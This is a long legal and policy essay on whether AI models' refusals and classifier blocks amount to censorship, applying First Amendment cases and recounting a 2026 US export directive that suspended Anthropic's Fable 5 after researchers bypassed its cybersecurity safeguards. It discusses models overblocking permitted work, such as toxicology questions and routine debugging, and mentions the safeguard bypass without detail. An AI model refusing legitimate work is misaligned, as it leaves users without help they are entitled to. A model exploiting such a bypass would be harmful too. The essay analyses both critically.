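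The claim about overblocking is less secure, because an AI company that refuses too much annoys paying customers, whereas a film board lost nothing by banning a film. Anthropic did narrow its biology rule after launch. But Balkin, writing about platforms under legal threat, argues that turning away very few speakers does little damage to a business that has a huge number of them. On that reasoning, commercial pressure should protect the many people who ask about lab results much better than it protects a few toxicologists.

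### What each safeguard would become

The burden of proof would move to the developer. A blocked user would only have to object, perhaps by pressing a button, and the developer would then have to justify the block or lift it. A strict copy of *Freedman* would go further, since a film board had to sue without waiting for the exhibitor to complain. That difference matters because users may not object. As Bloch-Wehba notes, people whose material a platform removes after a wrongful copyright complaint can send a counter-notice, but they rarely do.

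Deciding what the developer should have to prove is harder. Maryland's board had to show that the Constitution did not protect a film, and the board had not written that standard. A developer writes its own rule, so if it only has to show that a request fell within that rule, it will nearly always win against the vaccine researcher. For the burden to mean much, the developer would have to show that answering carries a real risk of harm. Requiring this for each request would eliminate the safety margin, because the developer already accepts that most requests in the margin are harmless. Requiring it for the rule as a whole could preserve the margin, but the developer would have to justify how wide it is.

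With a short, fixed review time, a block would lapse unless the developer defended it by the deadline. The right length depends on how long the person can wait, as it did for films and imported photographs. Someone in the middle of a conversation will probably give up within minutes. A laboratory planning months of work could wait several days for an exemption, but not the year that Dajaz1 spent offline.

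AI appeals need an independent decision-maker, and Nunziato's complaint about the British and Canadian appeals applies directly here. Running the same classifier again, or asking the team that wrote its rules, only gives the same body a second look. The reviewer should be someone who neither wrote the rule nor reports to the people who did. A judge could not hear every dispute, though. Balkin acknowledged the same problem with national security letters, which are FBI demands for data that come with a gag order. According to the notes in *HLR Free Speech Symposium*, Balkin said even the *Freedman* rules would not work for these letters because courts could not handle the thousands issued each year.

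The three *Freedman* requirements do not include a stated reason, probably because an exhibitor would almost certainly notice a ban. Nunziato treats notice as a precondition for the other safeguards, since people cannot challenge a decision they don't know about. An AI user would need to know which control was triggered and under what rule, and SpeechMap would also tell the user whether the rule came from the company or a government. Anthropic's API already names a category in many cases. SpeechMap reports that consumer apps do this unevenly, and describes a pop-up that doesn't identify what triggered it.

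Overrides have a precedent too. The US Supreme Court upheld a law that made filters a condition of federal funding for public libraries. Nunziato pointed out at the same event that two justices, whose votes were necessary to the result, relied on adults being able to have the filter removed. A verified access programme offers a similar override but is stricter, since a biologist has to prove who they are and why they want the answer, while an adult in a library only had to ask.

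### "You can still write it yourself"

The weakest of the five premises is that refusing to help resembles forbidding. Maryland convicted Freedman of a crime for showing a film, but someone Fable 5 refuses to help can still write the essay alone and publish it without penalty. They had the same freedom before the model existed, so it is hard to say what the refusal has taken from them. A human ghostwriter who declines a commission does not have to give the client a hearing.

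SpeechMap concedes that people can still write for themselves, but argues that this gets "less true every year" as AI becomes the tool people use for much of their professional, civic and personal writing. On this view, refusals make blocked topics harder to write about than other topics, so people write about them less. SpeechMap adds that English licensing controlled the printing press, and people came to regard it as censorship even though they could still talk freely in the town square.

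The comparison with the press is weaker than it first appears. An author refused by the Crown's licensers had nowhere else to print lawfully, but a user refused by one developer can try other companies' models or write the text themselves. The comparison would be much closer if all the leading models refused the same topics, or if a government decided what they all had to refuse.

The tax comparison is better, but a tax can be trivial or ruinous. SpeechMap offers no usage data to show which this is, such as how often blocked users finish the text some other way and how much longer that takes them. Its first tests of the returned Fable 5 found changes in only a small fraction of prompts, though it considers the government's role in setting the boundary more important than where the boundary is now. For now, the claim about dependence is a plausible forecast.

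Balkin's contrast between newspapers and platforms gives a better answer to the ghostwriter example. A ghostwriter chooses clients and turns them down one at a time, while a general-purpose AI model is open to almost everyone for almost any task. People organise their work around the model, and a single classifier rule applies to all of them at once. The developer has encouraged that reliance, so it owes users some explanation when it blocks them, even if a refusal is much less serious than a ban.

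The reply also overlooks people who want to read something rather than write it, such as the person who asked about lab results. "Look it up yourself" works well enough for common test results, but not when the user needs a model to analyse their own data, because that analysis isn't in any library. The Supreme Court also thought that the availability of another theatre would not have excused Chattanooga's refusal of *Hair*, although the theatre that refused the show was run by a city.

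How much a refusal resembles a prohibition depends on what the person loses. A user who gets a good answer from the fallback model loses very little, so a stated reason is probably enough. A researcher shut out of a whole field, or a customer whose account is suspended, has a much stronger claim to a deadline and an independent reviewer, with the burden of proof on the developer.

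## The case that a company's refusal is not censorship

A lawyer for an AI company would argue that because the company is private, users have no constitutional right to an answer, a reason or a hearing. The lawyer would add that the company has free speech rights of its own, which a law forcing it to answer might violate.

### Private companies and the Constitution

The First Amendment restricts only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. The U.S. Supreme Court restated this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case that resembles an account suspension. New York required cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City chose a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's. Two producers made a film criticising the nonprofit, which broadcast it, received complaints and eventually barred both producers from its services. They sued,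 arguing that the nonprofit was acting on the city's behalf, and lost by five votes to four.

A private body can become a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally only government performs, if government compels the act in dispute, or if the two act jointly. The Court held that hosting other people's speech is not such a function. Grocery stores put up community bulletin boards and comedy clubs host open mic nights, according to a passage quoted in *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors* (2019), on Eric Goldman's blog. Answering questions with an AI model is no closer than hosting speech to traditional government functions such as running elections. So if a company chose the refusal itself, the user's constitutional claim fails at the outset, though it might survive if government ordered the refusal.

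Armijo accepts that AI controls resemble censorship but still denies users a constitutional claim, because a company's moderation is protected speech whether or not it is automated. If a user can't sue over a human moderator's decision to delete a post, they can't sue when software makes the same decision.

### The developer's own right to refuse

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate posts. Texas prohibited them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that Texas probably could not enforce its rule against Facebook's main feed or YouTube's homepage, because choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression.

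The majority relied on older cases, which held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a political candidate's reply to criticism and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The organisers had let in almost everyone else, but the Court held that they did not lose their right to reject a few messages by being lenient. An AI developer could use the same argument, since its models refuse relatively few requests.

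However, the precedents protect a host only if it is engaged in expression of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre to admit high school students who were handing out pamphlets and collecting signatures. Copilot's refusal to summarise articles about the war in Gaza looks like an editorial choice, which makes it more like the parade. But Anthropic blocks toxicology questions because some of the people asking might be dangerous, not because it disagrees with the subject. That makes it more like a shop that won't sell certain chemicals to strangers. If courts accept that comparison, legislatures would have more room to regulate safety blocks than political refusals.

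Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised another doubt in a concurrence. If people decide to remove posts on a certain subject and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice. Barrett was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is hateful, because it is unclear whether a human made the choice. On this reasoning, a classifier trained on detailed written rules is probably protected. It is less clear whether a model's trained refusal is protected, since the model applies general preferences to a request that no person considered.

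Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, took a similar approach to recommendation feeds. In early August 2026 he declined to block a California law restricting children's use of personalised feeds, finding that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had not shown at this stage that their feeds were expressive. In his view, relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" to predict what users will like was not an expressive judgment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a company's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one. That distinction would help AI developers when they refuse requests.

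### Whose speech is an AI answer?

The platforms in *Moody* arranged posts that people had written, but an AI model composes the answer itself, and lawyers disagree about whose speech that is. Most of them ask whether government may restrict what a model produces. A legal right to appeal a refusal raises the reverse question of whether government may make a developer produce an answer or justify withholding it.

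An AI model's answer may be its developer's speech. According to Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested in a 2023 essay that this will be true in many common cases. EFF, a digital rights group, points to the choices developers make in training. A developer can tell the people who rate answers to reward those that match the scientific consensus on climate change, or those that deny it, and the finished model will reflect that instruction. If the output is the developer's speech, an order to answer is compelled speech, and a legislature could give a refused user few rights beyond those a rejected contributor has against a newspaper.

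An AI's output could instead be the user's speech. Salib attributes this view to an early draft by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reasoned that the government regulates a person when it bans material that person made by prompting an AI. A refused user would then resemble an author whose printer turned down the job. The author has lost something but has no constitutional claim against a private printer. A legislature might find it easier to require the printer to take the work, because the message would not be the printer's. Even so, in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages the designer objected to, even though customers would have commissioned them.

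Others argue from listeners' rights. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that government may not discriminate by viewpoint even when it restricts AI, because human readers' rights are at stake. But Sunstein says it is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, is more confident that it does, and thinks there is no need to find a human author. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad and to learn the prices of prescription drugs. A patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has a similar interest, and is injured if government blocks the answer.

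The listener's right doesn't help a refused user against the company, though it sounds like the right that suits them best. In both of those cases, someone wanted to supply the information and the government interfered. The Court wrote in the drug price case that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and there is no willing speaker when Anthropic itself declines to answer.

Salib argues that AI output is nobody's protected speech. Developers build a model to be able to say almost anything, can't predict its answers and would disagree with many of them. In Salib's example, a model asked for its favourite number could give infinitely many answers that its programmers would not. Users prompt a model because they want something they have not already thought of. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. AI output would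 therefore get only the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools for speech.

This seems right about most answers but less so about refusals, which are among the few outputs a developer chooses in advance. Anthropic can't predict what Fable 5 will say about a poem, but its staff wrote the rule that blocks toxicology questions.

Salib's theory would give a legislature the most room to create a right of appeal, although Salib's aim is to let lawmakers restrict dangerous outputs. This makes the theory difficult to use on behalf of refused users, because a government with more freedom to require answers would also have more freedom to forbid them. Salib would keep some limits on the government's power to decide what a model may say. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than giving government that power.

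### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to consider whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output left the question open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage child became attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide. Google had licensed Character Technologies' technology and hired some of its engineers. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected.

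On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. But Conway found that users have a right to receive the chatbot's "speech" and that Character Technologies could assert that right for them, according to a news report from MTSU, a Tennessee university. So a company may be able to defend an answer by invoking its users' rights, although those users have no such right against the company when it refuses to answer.

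The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for the court was who was speaking. Goldman also suggests that the defendants relied on listeners' rights to avoid saying whether they were publishing the chatbot's words, so that they could still deny it if someone sued them for defamation.

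Editors are normally responsible for what they print, which is a problem for developers who want an editor's right to refuse. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only lets the suit go ahead. Still, a company that argues in one case that its model's answers are not its speech will find it harder to argue in another case that an order to answer would compel it to speak.

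Free speech groups wanted a higher court to settle the matter quickly. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early rulings on a new technology can become accepted defaults for decades. Conway declined to send the question to a higher court at that point, and the parties later settled. By July 2026 courts had still given no definitive guidance, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. OpenAI is now defending a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack in which her husband died. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she argues that the First Amendment can't protect the company.

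All three plaintiffs are suing over something a model wrote. A developer whose model gives a harmful answer may face years of litigation, while one whose model wrongly refuses a harmless question risks little more than annoying a customer. This supports the claim that developers lean towards blocking, even if they don't want to censor anyone.

### Trying another model

A user whose request is refused can often go elsewhere, as with the Gaza material that Copilot declined to summarise. Users can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it on their own computers without a company's classifier or the risk of a suspended account. Someone with the right skills can retrain the model to refuse less. Competition may therefore correct some bad refusals faster than any appeal could.

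The Supreme Court has left some room for regulating hosts that users can't avoid. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), it accepted that government could have a legitimate reason to make cable companies carry local television stations. Cable companies controlled what reached their subscribers' homes, and Congress wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable. The *Moody* majority distinguished that purpose from Texas's wish to change the mix of views online. A law requiring AI developers to serve users they had refused would be easier to defend if a few developers had similar control, but this is hard to show while rival models give different answers.

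Switching to another developer helps much less when developers block similar requests. They may do this without coordinating, because they face the same kinds of lawsuit and worry about the same kinds of misuse. A toxicologist refused by four companies is no better off if each company decided independently. An open-weight model needs suitable hardware, may not be good enough for the toxicologist's work, and may itself be trained to refuse. A suspended customer may also have built software around one company's API and be unable to move it quickly.

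The objection is therefore strong for political questions that only one developer avoids and weak for research that all the best models block. Running the same prompts through every leading model would show how often each situation occurs.

### What the Constitution leaves open

Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, accepts that the First Amendment restrains only government but denies that this settles what free speech requires, because people's practical ability to speak and learn also depends on technology, economic structure and private power. When a digital company's speech interests conflict with its users', Balkin expects First Amendment rights mostly to benefit the company. Lakier, in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, similarly complains that the Court favoured property owners over people who need to use that property to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy,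 a legal blog, says that a Facebook ban generally does not violate the First Amendment, but cautions that freedom of speech as a principle can include freedom from private restrictions.

*Halleck* defeats the claim that the Constitution requires safeguards, but only for refusals that a company chose for itself. It leaves open whether a statute could require safeguards and whether a developer ought to adopt them.

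It is much less certain whether a statute could require these safeguards. Balkin expects reformers to treat disputes over online speech as questions of legislation and administration rather than constitutional law, much as American courts did with most economic regulation after the New Deal. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in *Moody* that judges should consider the old rules for common carriers, businesses that had to serve everyone. Those rules fit a telephone company better than an AI model, because a telephone company carries its customers' words without composing any of its own.

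In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) expects most such laws to fail under current doctrine, and regrets this. A duty to explain moderation decisions or respond to complaints can look like compelled speech, and Mei compares it to a state forcing people to display its motto. EPIC (*In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*) reads *Moody* more narrowly, as requiring courts to examine each practice separately.

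The Florida and Texas laws both required platforms to give users individual reasons for removing a post. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome and discourage moderation. Another thought the platforms only had to "scale up" a complaint and appeal process they already had. The Supreme Court did not choose between these views, and told both courts to ask whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression.

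By that standard, a law requiring developers to label each refusal and name its category looks defensible, since Anthropic's API already does this in many cases. Requiring human review of every disputed block would be harder to defend because it would cost far more. Giving an outside reviewer the power to order an answer would be harder still, because the order would resemble Florida's attempt to make a newspaper print a reply. Unless courts decide that safety blocks are not expression, the independent decision-maker central to *Freedman* may be the hardest safeguard for an American legislature to impose. The European Union is not bound by the First Amendment, and its Digital Services Act already gives platform users reasons and appeals.

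A developer can adopt any of these safeguards without waiting for a court or legislature, because its freedom to refuse a request also covers reviewing that refusal. The moral case for doing so rests on what users lose from a refusal and how far the developer has encouraged them to rely on its model. *Halleck* and *Moody* do not address either point. The main weakness of a voluntary procedure is that the company can narrow or drop it when it becomes expensive.

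Contract law could make a safeguard harder for a company to drop. If a developer's terms promised a decision on every suspension within ten days, a customer could sue over a missed deadline without making a First Amendment claim. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had broken a promise of confidentiality, because the law on promises applies to everyone. But a customer can enforce only what the company has promised, which is very little if the company says only that it "may" give reasons.

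Consumer law can also apply to deception that the contract doesn't address. One claim that survived in *Garcia* was brought under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices and concerned chatbots that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Therapist". A developer that sells access to a model and secretly weakens some of its answers, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5, might face a similar claim. Such a claim could force the developer to disclose the restriction, but the developer could then keep it in place.

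## Refusals that a government ordered or negotiated

If an official order compels an AI company to block something, the block is state action and the First Amendment applies. Officials can also obtain a restriction by asking, warning or bargaining, and the company may then announce it as its own. The Supreme Court addressed how to treat that kind of pressure in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a case about paperback books.

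### Thirty-five letters to a book wholesaler

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, and the governor appointed its nine unpaid members. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. It listed books and magazines that its members had voted "objectionable" for readers under 18, and wrote to the wholesalers who carried them. The list included the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. Max Silverstein & Sons, which supplied most of the state with the paperbacks of four New York publishers, received at least 35 of these letters. The commission typically thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, told it that the police had the same list, and mentioned its own duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity.

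After each letter, Silverstein stopped filling orders, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually came by to check. Silverstein testified that this was done to avoid "some sort of a court action".

When the publishers sued, the state replied that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), two years before *Freedman*. Justice Brennan accepted that ignoring a letter would have broken no law. But people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", he wrote, so Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary and the commission had imposed a prior restraint. Its system had fewer protections than the licensing schemes the Court had already struck down. Publishers got no notice, hearing or explanation, and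 no judge reviewed the list. Adults also lost access to the listed books, although the state's own attorney general conceded that several were not obscene.

The Court still allowed officials to talk to distributors, and a prosecutor may privately advise a bookseller on how to stay within the law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the commission needed only to soften its tone. He argued that any publisher or wholesaler who disagreed could sue, or ignore the letter and wait for a prosecution, and that these were substantial businesses with lawyers. The best evidence against this is that Silverstein had the same options and kept sending the books back.

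The court explained in a footnote that the publishers were the right plaintiffs because a wholesaler loses little by dropping a few titles, while a publisher loses its investment in the book. AI refusals have no obvious equivalent of the publisher. The developer has the most money at stake, but officials can pressure it, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with them. The blocked user has nothing to fear from the officials but has too little at stake to sue.

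### Proving a threat, and proving what it caused

The Court returned to this subject twice in 2024. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if the insurance market Lloyd's of London stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's had agreed. All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

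The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as threatening adverse government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at how much power the official has over the recipient, what the official said and how the recipient reacted, and no single factor is decisive. An offer of leniency counts just as a threat does. Officials may still criticise a speaker and urge others to cut ties. Vullo could also pursue the insurance violations, which the NRA did not dispute, but not in order to silence gun advocacy.

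The ruling only let the suit continue and left open whether Vullo was immune from damages. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2025, according to *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The NRA therefore got no remedy, even though it had won on the principle.

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19, and asked for an order to stop it. The justices held, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek one (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). According to the Court's opinion (*Murthy v. Missouri*, 2024), the main weakness was that the lower courts had not traced any particular removal to any particular official. The platforms also had their own reasons to moderate. Alito's dissent (2024)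 repeated the trial court's description of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", but the majority did not rule on whether the campaign was lawful.

A user whose request an AI refused would therefore have to prove both that officials made a threat aimed at speech and that the threat caused the refusal. The threat is sometimes easy to prove. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes a letter that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent to OpenAI in July 2025 after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey threatened to investigate the company for misleading consumers, which he had the power to do, and his complaint was about a political opinion. Government pressure over dangerous capabilities is harder to classify, and the most important example so far began three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

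### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received an export control directive from the US government, and it published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The directive told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

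Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report had reached the government. Anthropic said that the letter did not detail the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company complied but objected that one narrow bypass should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a transparent,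 fair process grounded in technical facts.

The negotiations took place in private. Anthropic reported on 30 June that in its tests, weaker models, its own and its competitors', could do everything the Amazon report described. It trained a new classifier anyway, "working closely with the government", and says this blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's paraphrase, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Commerce had to suspend the model.

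On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did, and sends them to Opus 4.8.

SpeechMap complains that the government ignored a better route, the executive order on early government access to new models that President Trump signed on 2 June. But Fortune (2026) says the order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which companies could share a model up to 30 days before release, so the framework may not have existed ten days after the signing. Anthropic also says the government was involved before the launch, having worked with the company and others to test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

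### Whose rule is it now?

According to SpeechMap, the classifier thresholds became "de facto regulation" on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No published standard governed the approval, and no procedure exists for reviewing it. SpeechMap argues that Anthropic can't loosen the cybersecurity filters even if it wants to, because it has just learned what happens when officials find a safeguard inadequate.

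Anthropic calls the outcome a "constructive resolution" and promises to keep refining the classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. The two accounts are compatible. Nothing in Anthropic's account stops it from changing the thresholds, just as Silverstein was free to keep selling *Peyton Place*, but a sensible company would ask Commerce first.

Anthropic's promises to the government make that kind of consultation routine. Officials will get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic will also report significant bypasses and give officials its fixes to test. In December 2026, the current Fable models still send offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. SpeechMap would predict this, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic was already blocking such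 requests before the directive.

The biology filter is a better test. SpeechMap argued that outsiders could not tell whether officials had made demands about it, because if the filter already met a demand, nothing visible would change. Anthropic has narrowed the filter since launch, so officials probably did not require it to stay at its original setting, though they may have approved the change.

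Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would at least give officials a published rule to follow. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. If an order had to state its scores, a judge could check them, but the scale needs outside scrutiny before a court relies on it because the companies it applies to are writing it.

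### A request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was suspended, OpenAI was preparing its next models, the GPT-5.6 series. On 26 June it released them only to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". In its announcement, quoted by Fortune, OpenAI attributed the restriction to the US government ("At their request"). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government had seen a preview of the models and then asked OpenAI not to release them publicly.

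Other reports describe a tighter arrangement than the announcement does. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", and traces the request to two White House offices. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The wider launch came in July, after the delay that DW describes.

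OpenAI presents the arrangement as voluntary. Whether a court would agree might depend on a call in which, sources told Tom's Hardware, Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without approval. If so, the warning came from the head of the department that had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and OpenAI complied. Those facts resemble the ones in *Vullo*. In support of OpenAI's account, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order against Anthropic.

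Even a clear threat might not be enough, because *Vullo* concerns threats made to punish or suppress speech, but officials were worried about models that find flaws in software. SpeechMap concludes that the legal rules on government pressure do not apply when officials are not targeting speech. That seems right about informal requests, but it is too pessimistic about formal orders and licences, where the government's purpose matters much less.

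### An export licence for source code

The closest precedent began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition and said he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, though it later exempted the paper. Export included posting the code online where a foreigner might read it. In 1996 President Clinton moved responsibility for these licences to a Commerce Department bureau. Thirty years later the same bureau, since renamed, issued the Fable 5 directive.

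A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) held that source code is expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a machine do something. Fletcher replied that a text does not lose all constitutional protection just because it also has a function. All three judges agreed that a licensing scheme's purpose is irrelevant to whether it is a prior restraint, so it did not matter that the regulators had no wish to suppress ideas.

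Fletcher then applied the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral, so the limit could be meaningless. Appeals within the department only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Because the scheme lacked both adequate time limits and judicial review, Fletcher did not decide whether the government also had to go to court itself.

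Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He noted that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in reading the code, and that the export rules covered hardware as well as software. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The decision has limited authority because the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). It is also an imperfect fit for AI models. Bernstein had written the code himself, and it filled fewer than four printed pages. A model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) are unreadable, and Fletcher expressly left open the status of code that only machines can read. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms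 but not weights. They think the amendment also protects text that people produce with a model.

Mark and Scher believe that restricting the release of dangerous models is in the public interest, but they still expect the *Freedman* requirements to apply. They argue that a law requiring government approval before a developer releases a model or opens its API would be an administrative prior restraint, which needs clear standards as well as the *Freedman* safeguards. They think the safeguards would be unnecessary, as they were for park permits in Chicago, if courts treated safety tests as content-neutral because the tests look for dangerous conduct rather than opinions. They don't rely on this argument, because the tests consist largely of reading what the model writes, and a rule against answers about biological weapons is a rule about content.

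### The Fable 5 order against the safeguards

If a court treated the June directive as a licensing decision about speech, the burden of proof would belong to the Commerce Department. The directive instead placed it on Anthropic, which had to shut the models down first and then satisfy the department. Commerce did not go to court, and its letter did not give Anthropic specific facts to dispute.

The government has met this burden in a case about the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how the weapon works, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Under the national security standard from the Pentagon Papers case, a court can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge found the danger great enough and blocked the article. Then a newspaper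 published a letter containing the material, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could review the order, as Mark and Scher recount.

*United States v. The Progressive* often helps people who want to restrict dangerous information, because it is a rare case of an American court approving such a ban. It helps the Commerce Department less, because the government had to start the lawsuit and prove the danger, and the ban became pointless once people could get the information elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things would have been central before a judge. Mark and Scher add that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

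The directive was in force for 18 days, well under the 74 that the Supreme Court allowed for seized photographs. But *Freedman* requires a fixed limit, and neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions one. The suspension was short because officials and the company reached a deal, and a company with less money or fewer engineers might have waited much longer. The stricter classifier that came out of the deal has no end date either. It has already affected far more days of coding than the suspension did, though much less severely, because users still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

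The process did not require a judge's ruling. CAISI's tests provided a second opinion, but CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. In *Blount v. Rizzi* the Supreme Court refused to accept even the Post Office's trial-like internal hearing in place of a court, and an unpublished test is much less like a court proceeding than that hearing was.

In *FW/PBS*, Justice O'Connor reasoned partly that the government need not go to court when the business it restricts has a strong incentive to sue. Anthropic had that incentive, because its best product had just disappeared, and it presumably could have sued. It negotiated instead, probably because a deal was faster and because it needs the government's goodwill for its next model. Its choice is some evidence that Justice Brennan was right that the government should have to sue, even when the other side is rich.

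*Freedman* allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo, so the government would not have had to leave Fable 5 on sale while a court deliberated. Commerce could have sent the same letter on the Friday and filed its case early the next week. This would have done little harm to security, since officials would only have had to write down their concerns and show them to a judge, in private if necessary.

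### What a blocked programmer could prove

The directive itself applied to Anthropic. A programmer whose debugging request the new classifier blocks in July has the separate problem of showing that the government was involved at all. SpeechMap describes this as "unrecoverable even in principle".

That overstates the difficulty for cybersecurity. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had years of scattered contacts between many officials and several platforms. Here a single order led to a single classifier, and Anthropic has said publicly that it trained the classifier with the government and that the classifier blocks more routine coding. A tester with saved results from before 12 June could rerun the same prompts and identify requests that only the new version blocks. Litigation could also uncover the company's correspondence with the government. Anthropic's likely defence is the one the platforms had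 in *Murthy*, that it had its own reasons. It already used a wide safety margin, and it says it moved quickly to fix the bypass despite thinking it minor. A judge might well conclude that Anthropic would have trained much the same classifier without the order.

SpeechMap's pessimism is justified for every other kind of refusal. A company that anticipates what officials want and quietly provides it leaves no order or letter for a court to find.

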